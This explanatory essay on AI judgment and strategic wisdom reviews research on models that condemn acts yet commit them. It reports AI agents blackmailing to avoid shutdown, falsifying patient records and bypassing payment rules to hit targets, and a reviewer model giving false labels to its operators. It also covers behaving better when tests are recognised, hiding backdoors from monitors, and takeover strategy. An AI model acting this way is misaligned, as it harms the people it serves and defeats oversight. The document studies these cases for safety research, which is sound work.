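An agent that proposes price-fixing after describing it as illegal already knows that it is illegal. Carlsmith's distinction between capability and disposition in philosophy also applies to practical judgment and strategy. He worries more about disposition because he expects capability to come by default. He treats disposition as a problem of elicitation, which means getting an AI to do work it can already do well. This may be especially hard in ethics, where people struggle to evaluate the results.

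The distinction changes what it means for wisdom to lag. If models can't judge well, general progress will probably help, and the question is how soon. If they can judge well but don't act on it, their judgment could improve every year without improving their behavior. Their behavior could even get worse, because more capable agents can find more ways around rules.

### Comparing verdicts with actions

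Researchers can test whether a model lacks judgment or fails to use it by asking the model whether an action is wrong, then putting it in a position to take that action. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), the model first judges each scenario as an outside observer, then faces a matching situation as the agent, where software records what it does. The paper calls the difference between verdict and action the judgment-action gap, which psychologists have long studied in people.

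Suppose researchers write 100 scenarios, such as one in which an agent could backdate a safety inspection so that a shipment leaves on time. A model condemns the act in 95 scenarios and commits it in 30. Even if it committed all five acts that it didn't condemn, that leaves

30 − 5 = 25 violations, and 25 / 30 ≈ 83%

so at least 83% of its violations were acts that it considers wrong. Now suppose an older model condemned only 70 of the acts and also committed 30. It might have committed exactly the 30 it saw nothing wrong with. Between the two models, judgment improved a great deal, conduct didn't improve at all, and a gap may have opened where there was none.

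A weakness of the test is that asking whether it is wrong to backdate an inspection tells the model what the moral problem is, whereas an agent has to notice the problem while arranging a shipment. The 83% result shows that the model knew the standard, but it may not have realised that the standard applied. Researchers therefore also need to know what the model noticed before it acted.

### The blackmail experiment

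Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent acts harmfully against the people it works for, provides some evidence on this question. Anthropic gave models a goal and access to a fictional company's emails. A model would learn from the emails that the person planning to shut it down was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In a more extreme version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

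*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes typical reasoning from a model that chose blackmail. The model conceded that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" and called this an ethical grey area. It went ahead because its main goal was to serve American interests, which it couldn't do if it was shut down.

The model clearly identified the moral problem. But calling something a grey area is milder than condemning it, so this example doesn't show that the model acted against its own verdict. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect record of the reasons for its choice. Clearer evidence comes from experiments that collected both a verdict and an action.

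### Breaking rules under pressure

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 workplace tasks, each with a performance target that was hard to meet honestly. In one task, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. Another 25 had a laboratory result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10.0. One model decided without evidence that these results were data entry errors and overwrote all 25 records.

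The models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints in between 0% and 62.8% of runs. Li and colleagues then showed each model its own violations and asked it to judge them. Adding up their results for all the models gives

247 / 298 ≈ 83%

of violations that the same model later called unethical, ranging from 60.9% for gpt-oss-20b to 95.7% for Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. These models could usually recognise the misconduct. However, they judged it with the whole record in front of them, which is easier than noticing it during the task. A model that condemned everything would also score 100% on this measure, and other language models, unchecked by people, decided which runs were violations in the first place.

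In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) looked at what agents had noticed before they acted. They tested 12 open models on office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule, which was either in an internal document or in the user's instructions. In half of the runs with a rule, the software also told the agent not to stop until the task was done and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

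| Where the rule was | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Under persistence, 98.3% of document-rule violations came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In 87 of a sample of 98 of these violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. The sample came only from tasks where the agent had obeyed the rule without the extra pressure, so the figure may not hold for violations in general.

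In one task, a payment needed two signatures but had only one. The agent, Gemma 4 12B, had access to an emergency option meant for re-sending payments that a bank had returned. It noted this purpose, then used the option to make the payment anyway. When the user had stated the two-signature rule, the same model kept refusing to pay through all six reminders.

So the model could understand the rule and follow it. But these results also make capability harder to separate from disposition. An agent that thinks a user's request outranks the finance department's rules may be following its best, but bad, judgment about who is in charge. It would then lack some judgment and also fail to use the rest.

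A low violation rate can also reflect incompetence. In Lee and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-20b often didn't use the work tools at all, which explains some of its apparent restraint.

### What newer models do

Conduct hasn't improved steadily with capability. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that the violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8%, and GPT's rose from 6.3% (GPT-5.1) to 21.2% (GPT-5.5). GPT-5.5 could still recognise 14 of its 17 violations as unethical afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs. These differences between leading models of similar age are too large for capability alone to determine conduct.

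Blackmail has almost vanished from Anthropic's own tests, and the Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer do it. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues show how Anthropic achieved this. They started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations only reduced the rate to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

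The most efficient training data consisted of conversations, none involving agents, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. A small set of these conversations reduced misconduct to about 1%, or to zero according to the post's introduction. But the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles.

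Encouragingly, practice at judging other people's dilemmas improved the model's conduct in its own. This suggests that its poor conduct came partly from shallow judgment. A model that learns to explain why blackmail is wrong is less likely to settle for calling it a "grey area".

These are a company's tests of its own models, and models may behave well partly because they recognise a test. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being evaluated, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, directly on scenarios resembling the test, so Opus 4.5's restraint might be more robust. Checking this would require repeating the experiment on Opus 4.5.

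### Would a pause or a second opinion help?

If a model can recognise most of its violations afterwards, an obvious remedy is to make it check its plan beforehand. Suppose an agent commits violations in 30% of tasks, a reviewer catches 83% of them in advance, and the agent always obeys. The rate falls to

0.30 × (1 − 0.83) ≈ 5%

Li and colleagues asked for the verdicts only after the agents had acted, so their results can't show whether the agents would have acted on them. There is reason to doubt it, because the AI research agents that received warnings from AI reviewers mostly added caveats and carried on.

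Most of Lee and colleagues' agents wrote down the rule they were about to break, so thinking before acting wasn't enough to stop them. But the reminders they received told them to reread the user's request and keep going, which directs attention to the goal, and nobody had asked them to think about the rule. Telling them to reread the rules instead would be a simple and useful experiment.

A second opinion also helps little if the reviewer shares the agent's bias. Lynch and colleagues had models read transcripts in which another model refused an instruction on ethical grounds, then label whether it had complied. The correct label was "non-compliant", but when the prompt said that "non-compliant" labels would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. With the same transcripts, it was wrong in 16.7% of cases when the prompt said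 instead that "compliant" labels would be discouraged.

A stricter definition of non-compliance cut the wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, but in most cases the model then gave no valid label, usually because it refused to. A refusal is much better than a false label because whoever runs the system at least learns that the reviewer objects. Lynch and colleagues worry that an agent could covertly undermine a project it dislikes, and that an AI reviewer could then hide this because it dislikes the project too.

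### Why models act against good judgment

One explanation is that training rewards finishing the task. A model that earns reward for a passed test or a completed order may learn to treat rules as obstacles. If so, violations should increase with pressure to finish and decrease if developers reward honest reports that a task is impossible. The effect of persistence fits this explanation well. In Lee and colleagues' sample, agents cited the user's goal as their reason in 83% of violations under persistence, and half of the violations that persistence added came before any reminder. Kutasov and colleagues doubt that rewards caused the blackmail, because further reinforcement learning reduced misconduct in their experiment. But their training tasks were meant to make the model harmless, so the experiment couldn't show the effect of rewarding models for finishing office work or software.

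Models may also fail to recognise that a situation calls for judgment. If so, they should behave much better when someone points out the problem, and their reasoning before a violation should rarely mention it. Lynch and colleagues found this pattern when users asked for help with something harmful. GPT-5.5 sometimes helped a fictional founder hide a $35,000 payment to himself without mentioning fraud, but in other runs it noticed the fraud and refused. Familiar cues seem to matter too. In two of Li and colleagues' scenarios, agents analysed experimental data in nearly identical ways, but they committed violations in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article and 4.5% when applying to renew a government grant.

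Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail in a similar way. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. In the unfamiliar role of an agent, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and done what an AI in such a story would do. One test supports this explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. But failure to recognise the problem can't explain why some agents wrote down a rule and then broke it.

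The remaining explanation is that the model's values differ from ours. If so, pointing out the problem won't help, and the model will depart from its instructions in a consistent direction even without pressure to finish. The labelling experiment is the best evidence for this, because changing only the consequence of a label changed the answer. Claude's values there weren't obviously bad, since it was protecting refusals to assist with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems, but it gave its operators false information when it could have declined. The difference may also be much subtler. Carlsmith imagines an AI with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty. This concept agrees with ours in ordinary cases and might differ in unusual ones, so people could work with the AI for years without noticing.

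### Are capable models drawn towards wisdom?

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who until recently directed a British government-funded programme on AI safety, thinks things are going much better than this. According to *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he believes that models have an internal axis running from good to evil, that learning from human writing starts them slightly on the good side, and that training on written principles moves them further toward good. He thinks cultural evolution brought people's values close enough to what is actually good for careful reflection to take them the rest of the way. He now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5%.

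His main evidence is his own conversations with models, which he admits he can't pass on to anyone else. They also test only what models say, so they can't show whether models act as wisely as they judge. Claude Opus 4 was one of the first models to do well on his private tests of wisdom, but it is also the model that blackmailed people in 96% of runs. He considered Opus 4.7 a step in the wrong direction, yet it had no violations in Li and colleagues' tests. He prefers Fable 5, which formed price-fixing cartels in most of its simulated businesses.

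Davidad attributes Claude's ruthless business conduct to part of its training, in which Anthropic tells Claude that it is in a test where breaking the rules is acceptable. He thinks Claude learned from this that tests are games and that what it does in games doesn't matter. He also thinks a wise AI would treat simulations as real because it can never be sure that it isn't in one. If he is right, a model can seem wise in conversation and still learn to set its wisdom aside.

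He also argues that badly behaved products don't sell, so competition favours good ones. This argument holds for faults that customers notice and dislike, but in the sycophancy experiments many people preferred the flattering assistant. He thinks that training with automatic checks makes models less wise, and blames it for OpenAI's o3 lying. Since developers rely heavily on such training, his theory doesn't imply that more capable models will be wiser by default.

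A deeper objection is that good strategy also serves bad aims. An honest shopkeeper with foresight knows that cheating loses customers, but a swindler with foresight may spend ten years building up trust before stealing the pension fund, and for most of that time the two behave identically. Davidad's answer depends on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, and on the hope that capable minds will discover these truths and care about them. But a mind could discover these truths without caring about them. Such a model would pass every test of moral judgment, and as its strategic competence grew, it would get better at misbehaving only when nobody was checking.

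## Can judgment be advanced ahead of technical skill, and should it be?

Kutasov and colleagues made Claude behave better by training it on conversations about ethical dilemmas, so developers can deliberately improve at least some kinds of judgment. Advancing judgment ahead of technical skill is harder, because a method has to improve judgment more than it improves other capabilities.

### Training metacognition

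Training usually rewards a model's output, so a model can earn the reward with an answer that looks wise but came from a bad strategy. Johnson and colleagues propose two ways to reward the strategy as well. Developers could first train a model to choose a strategy, for example to recognise when it knows too little to answer, and then train it to carry it out. Or the model could state its strategy and answer together, and earn the reward only if both are right.

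A model advising Ana about her father would get no credit for telling her to remove the rug if it gave "trust the family's instincts" as its strategy. Requiring both the right recommendation and the right strategy makes lucky guesses rarer. A model that chooses at random between two recommendations is right half the time, but only one time in twelve if it must also name the right one of six strategies.

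The weakest step is assuming that the model used the strategy it stated. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that models make up explanations that don't match their reasoning, so the training might only teach a model to name the right strategy without using it. Someone also has to decide which strategy was right, and people disagree about that most in the cases that need wisdom.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that current models may never reach human-level metacognition through training alone. Developers could instead add checkpoints to the software that make a model stop and look for outside help when its confidence drops below a set level. But this relies on the model's confidence being accurate, since a model that is 95% confident in a false diagnosis will pass a checkpoint set at 80%.

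Benchmarks could catch some of these failures, but Johnson and colleagues think no advance test can replace real-world experience, so they want people to introduce autonomous AI slowly. That is hard to reconcile with the hope of getting judgment ready before fast technical progress makes it urgent.

### Testing for epistemic virtue

Tests of epistemic virtue measure the habits of a trustworthy reasoner, such as consistency and a willingness to give unwelcome answers. Forethought suggests asking an AI pairs of questions that differ only in whose interests are at stake. For example, a tester could ask whether a regulator should make a company publish its safety tests, naming the AI's developer in one version and a rival in the other. If the AI favours publication 80% of the time for the rival and 50% for its developer, it is probably biased. The tester can find this out without knowing which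 policy is right.

In another of Forethought's tests, people discuss a topic with the AI and then answer factual questions about related matters. If they do worse than people who didn't talk to it, the AI may be misleading them even if every sentence it wrote was true.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. A model that gives everyone the same bad advice will pass the first test, and the second works only where somebody knows the answers. Models can also recognise tests, as the blackmail experiments suggested, and behave better in them than elsewhere.

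### Better data

Gabriel Recchia, a prizewinner in the AI Impacts competition, proposes building datasets for skills that wisdom requires, such as finding errors, noticing when small errors add up, and spotting misleading statements. Developers could train models on the examples or include them in prompts. Someone writing such a dataset can insert a misleading statistic into a sound policy memo and know exactly what the model should find.

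It is doubtful that skill at finding planted errors carries over to natural ones. A model might become excellent at finding altered statistics but still miss a bad assumption that the memo's author and every reader share. One of the judges, Linh Chi Nguyen, also remarked that the essay didn't examine whether more training data improves wisdom.

Another prizewinner, Chris Leong, compared several ways to train wise AI, including having a model imitate people whom the developer considers wise. This avoids having to define wisdom, but the model can be only as good as the developer's choice of people, so a developer that mistakes boldness for wisdom will train the model to be bold.

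Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) recommends starting now on data that takes human time to collect, such as recordings of researchers' internal discussions. More AI labour later won't speed this up much, because nobody can record a conversation after it has happened. Such recordings might also capture some of the changes of mind that Dai worried were missing from philosophers' published work.

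### Models that check one another

Johnson and colleagues also suggest having independently trained models debate or cross-examine each other before a system gives its final answer. They report no results for this proposal.

The method depends on the models making different mistakes. Suppose three models each answer 20% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, all three will agree on a wrong answer in

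0.2³ = 0.8%

of cases. Now suppose that half of each model's errors come from something all three share, such as a popular misconception in their training text. They will then agree on a wrong answer about 10% of the time. Each model is as accurate as before, but a user who treats agreement as proof will be misled more than twelve times as often.

Cross-examination may still help when one model is more capable than the others. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, pointed out that following an argument can be easier than finding it. A weaker, trusted model could therefore question a stronger, untrusted one. He cited an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 tried to hide backdoors, or secret weaknesses, in its code. The researchers' checking procedures were partly effective. Code is a favourable case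 because a backdoor is either there or not, whereas a weak judge of a philosophical debate could find the wrong side more convincing.

### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog describes a way to raise AI's philosophical skill above that of the people who train it. Human philosophers write tests and grade a set of models, and developers use the grades to train better ones. If people can recognise better philosophy than they can write, the resulting models will be somewhat better philosophers than their graders. Those models then grade the next generation, and so on. At every stage, the graders are supposed to reward good reasoning even if they disagree with the conclusion.

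Suppose that 95% of a human philosopher's grade depends on the quality of the reasoning and 5% on something irrelevant, such as a confident tone. The first generation of models learns this taste. When those models become graders, they apply it with a fresh 5% error of their own, and so does every later generation. The share of the tenth generation's grades that depends on good reasoning is then

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

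If each generation's grades rise by 10 points, the tenth generation's reasoning improves by only 6 points. Over all ten generations, grades rise by 100 points while reasoning improves by about 76.

The result is much better if more competent philosophers also make smaller errors as graders. Let the fresh error halve with each generation, from 5% to 2.5% and so on:

| Generation | Share due to good reasoning, same fresh error each time | Share due to good reasoning, fresh error halves |
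| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 93% |
| 5 | 77% | 91% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 90% |

The ladder's weakest assumption is that errors shrink in this way. We can't tell from the grades alone, because they rise by 10 points a generation whether or not errors shrink. An initial error of 5% may also be optimistic. In Drucker and Mahowald's test, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples as trained philosophers. If each generation introduced a new 20% error, good reasoning would account for only 11% of the tenth generation's grades.

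Bentham's Bulldog suggests building several ladders with different models and trusting the answers on which they converge. If the ladders' errors were unrelated, their answers would diverge, which would be a warning. But the models could all err in the same direction if they had all learned from the same human text to favour confident prose. Human philosophers could also recheck a sample of each generation's work. Even if they couldn't grade a tenth-generation argument as a whole, they could still recognise a bad counterexample in it.

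### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Shulman's plan, as he described it to 80,000 Hours, doesn't require anyone to grade philosophy. Developers would write down rules of good reasoning and train AIs to follow them. One rule might be to ask whether an argument would still seem convincing if the political sides were reversed. Researchers would measure how well different sets of rules do on questions with known answers, then choose a small, simple set so that nobody could hide the answers they wanted in the rules. Next, they would train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and improve the rules until the deception failed. They would wait until then to apply the rules to questions nobody can check.

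Rules can make a large difference in science. Shulman says only about half of the studies in prestigious journals may hold up when other researchers repeat them. Some journals now accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results, so researchers can't choose their hypothesis to fit the data. According to Shulman, studies published this way hold up about as well as their statistics imply.

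Bentham's Bulldog describes a version in which developers train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, such as by giving more or less weight to intuition. The developers test them on questions whose answers can be checked, then ask the best performers philosophical questions.

Suppose that one AI gives up an intuition whenever a simpler theory conflicts with it, and another keeps its strongest intuitions. Out of 1,000 questions in physics, mathematics and forecasting, the first gets 820 right and the second 760, so anyone choosing by test score would pick the first. But in ethics, one of the simplest theories is that nothing matters, and the main evidence against it is intuition. An AI that gives up intuitions for simpler theories might therefore reach a terrible answer in ethics.

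This step from checkable to uncheckable questions is the weakest in the plan. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that good reasoning may work differently for the two kinds of question, and that it may not correct bad starting intuitions. But training a superintelligence might remove common human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because we can't picture it.

Researchers could narrow the gap by testing the rules on harder questions whose answers we now know. Shulman suggests checking whether an AI given only the information available in 1900 could predict quantum mechanics. But there is only one history to learn from. Correcting a model's predictions about quantum mechanics also indirectly teaches it something about nuclear weapons, so its forecast about those is no longer a fair test. Researchers could collect millions of fairly independent examples from individual people's lives,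 but they would learn little from them about how to predict a scientific revolution or a war.

The plan starts with AI that is already very good at checkable questions, so it might shorten the lag, but it couldn't advance judgment ahead of technical skill.

### The case for putting judgment first

Advancing judgment differentially means improving it relative to other abilities. In the example of an 18-month lag at the start, AI's time horizon doubled every four months and grew about 23-fold before judgment reached expert level. Suppose a project brings expert judgment forward by six months but also brings expert technical skill forward by two. The lag shrinks to 14 months, and the time horizon grows by a factor of

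2^(14/4) ≈ 11

before judgment catches up. A project that brings both forward by six months leaves the lag unchanged and gives everyone six months less to prepare.

A 2024 Forethought essay argues for advancing judgment first because the worst outcomes would mostly be mistakes. Hardly anyone with power wants AI to take over or humanity to die out, so better-informed leaders should avoid many of the decisions that could lead to either. The essay's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover would fall by more than half if people could be expected to have reasonable beliefs about the danger. This is a personal guess, and it assumes that leaders act on what they believe. Two rivals might both understand the danger and race anyway because neither trusts the other to stop.

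An early start might also have lasting effects, because people are more willing to support a method of finding the truth before they know which side it will favour. A political party that expects AI forecasts to vindicate its policies may help pay for them, but it might try to ban them after the first embarrassing result.

Forethought warns that much of this work could soon become obsolete. AI methods that make use of more computing power have tended to beat methods that build in human expertise, a pattern researchers call the bitter lesson. A forecasting procedure carefully designed for today's models may be useless for next year's. It would be better to work on things that become more useful as computing power grows and that companies aren't already rushing to build. Forethought's examples include software that writes forecasting questions and later checks the answers, and research on which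 kinds of argument lead people towards the truth. The research on arguments is urgent because a researcher can withhold recent history from a model but can't make a person forget it.

An important objection is that better judgment may require greater general capability. Shulman thinks the skills needed for good forecasting are closely connected to those that make AI productive in general. A programming agent, for instance, has to predict whether its code will crash. Dai has asked whether AI can reason well in fields with little data without first learning as efficiently as people do, an ability that would probably speed up its progress in everything else. Nguyen had a similar worry about another competition entry, which proposed training models to combine information from different contexts. Nguyen guessed that this would advance dangerous capabilities too much for the benefit to philosophy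 to justify.

The objection is strongest against new training methods. It is weaker against audits or having models check each other, because these mostly make better use of abilities models already have. They are therefore the safest place to start, though they may not close a large gap.

Johnson and colleagues accept that building wise AI would add risks compared with halting all AI progress. But they think it is clearly preferable to developers' current approach of increasing AI's capabilities as fast as they can without wise metacognition.

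### Cheap tools and scarce trust

Even if AI develops judgment late, it might make good tools for judgment much easier to build. Forethought's 2026 article argues that weak models used to be the main obstacle, but that the main obstacle now is that few people have put serious effort into building the tools. Once AI can do most of the research and engineering, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. The hard part will then be getting people to trust the right tools and making sure the tools are accurate where their answers are hard to check.

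Human judgment will also become a larger part of the cost. Suppose a tool costs £1 million to develop, including £100,000 to pay people to grade its answers. If automation cuts the other costs by 90%, the total falls to £190,000, and grading's share rises from 10% to 53%. Developers will be tempted to let AI do the grading too, which brings back the problem of compounding errors.

Forethought has two main worries about rapid progress. The first, which it calls epistemic misalignment, is that a powerful tool could steer people towards false beliefs without anyone noticing. For example, a government might rely on such a tool to decide which AIs are conscious, and then mistreat minds that can suffer or hand over power to ones that feel nothing. The second is trust lock-in. People adopt tools they trust and trust tools that others have adopted, so an early but mediocre tool could keep its position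 for years, especially if it recommends itself and criticises its rivals.

These problems are more serious for some tools than for others. A forecasting system can earn trust through its record. A system that rules on what is misinformation could gain enormous influence without deserving it. An AI that does conceptual research may be the hardest to judge, because people can't easily distinguish an explanation that clarifies a question from one that only feels satisfying. Forethought wants developers to make such tools open to inspection, and suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money concentrate on evaluating the tools, which could cost less than building them.

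Good advice doesn't help if decision-makers ignore it. Forecasting with probabilities and published scores has never become common practice in most institutions, although some people are very good at it. Forethought expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, partly because people are already used to measuring AI performance with numbers.

Shulman thinks public AI advice would also change officials' incentives. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a minister who paid for a vaccine before the trials had finished risked embarrassment if it failed. If everyone could see that a trusted AI had recommended the purchase, the minister would be safer following the advice than ignoring it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that politics is also about power. An opposition party might ask its own AI how to delay the vaccine until after the election, and better advice would help it do so.

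Rivals also need a reason to trust the same advice. Shulman hopes that developers with opposing politics will train AIs for accuracy and find that they give the same answers, much as scientists of every religion agree about the age of the dinosaurs. This is harder when one country is far ahead in AI. It won't want to hand over its best model, and the other country can't rule out a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. Having weaker models cross-examine the stronger one might help, but Shulman expects this to solve only part of the problem.

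### Advice to pause

Dai proposes deliberately improving AI advisers' strategic skill while AIs are still close to human level, so that they would see the danger of self-improvement and help to arrange a worldwide pause. Others have suggested that AIs should refuse to work on more capable successors. Dai would rather have them persuade and assist people, which has one advantage over refusal because a company can replace a model that refuses.

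In another version of the idea, people across society rely on wise AI advisers for all kinds of decisions. People trust the advisers because they reason reliably, and the advisers share enough methods and evidence to check each other's conclusions. They will all advise against runaway self-improvement if and only if it is dangerous, and people can coordinate around that advice.

A common objection is that plenty of strategically competent humans already think it is a bad idea to build superintelligence now. What they lack is a way to make everyone stop. Shared advice could help with this, as a simple game shows. Suppose two companies each get 10 if both pause and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. A company that thinks its rival will pause with probability p does better by pausing if

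10p > 8p + 4(1 − p), so p > 2/3

Trusted advisers could raise p above two-thirds by recommending a pause to both companies and telling each that the other got the same advice. But suppose the second company listens to a different adviser, which plays down the danger, and comes to believe that racing alone is worth 12. It will then race whatever the first company does. If the first company knows this, it will race too, even though its own adviser was right.

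The advisers would also have to get the timing right. Shulman opposes an early, voluntary pause because he thinks a few extra months will be worth far more once AI is rapidly improving itself. He also expects only the most worried companies to take part, which would strengthen the least worried ones. An AI that persuaded one careful company to stop now might therefore make things worse. Shulman is more sympathetic to a binding agreement between all the great powers.

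More seriously, as Dai acknowledges, better strategy would help a misaligned AI take over. Such an AI might also recommend a pause, because a more capable successor might not share its goals. So the recommendation alone wouldn't show that the AI was aligned. Dai offers the plan to people who are fairly confident that near-human AIs will be aligned but worry about what comes after them. Anyone without that confidence has reason to improve calibration and error-finding before long-range strategy, because those two skills would probably be less useful to an AI plotting against people.

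Developers may also train away advice they don't want. Pausing development would cost an AI company a lot of money, and the company could use reinforcement learning to discourage its models from warning about the risks of more capable AI. If the training worked, the models might sincerely underestimate the danger. Auditors could check for this by giving a model the same evidence of risk about its developer's next AI and about an invented product from a different industry. A model that urged caution only about the invented product would be a poor adviser on whether to pause.
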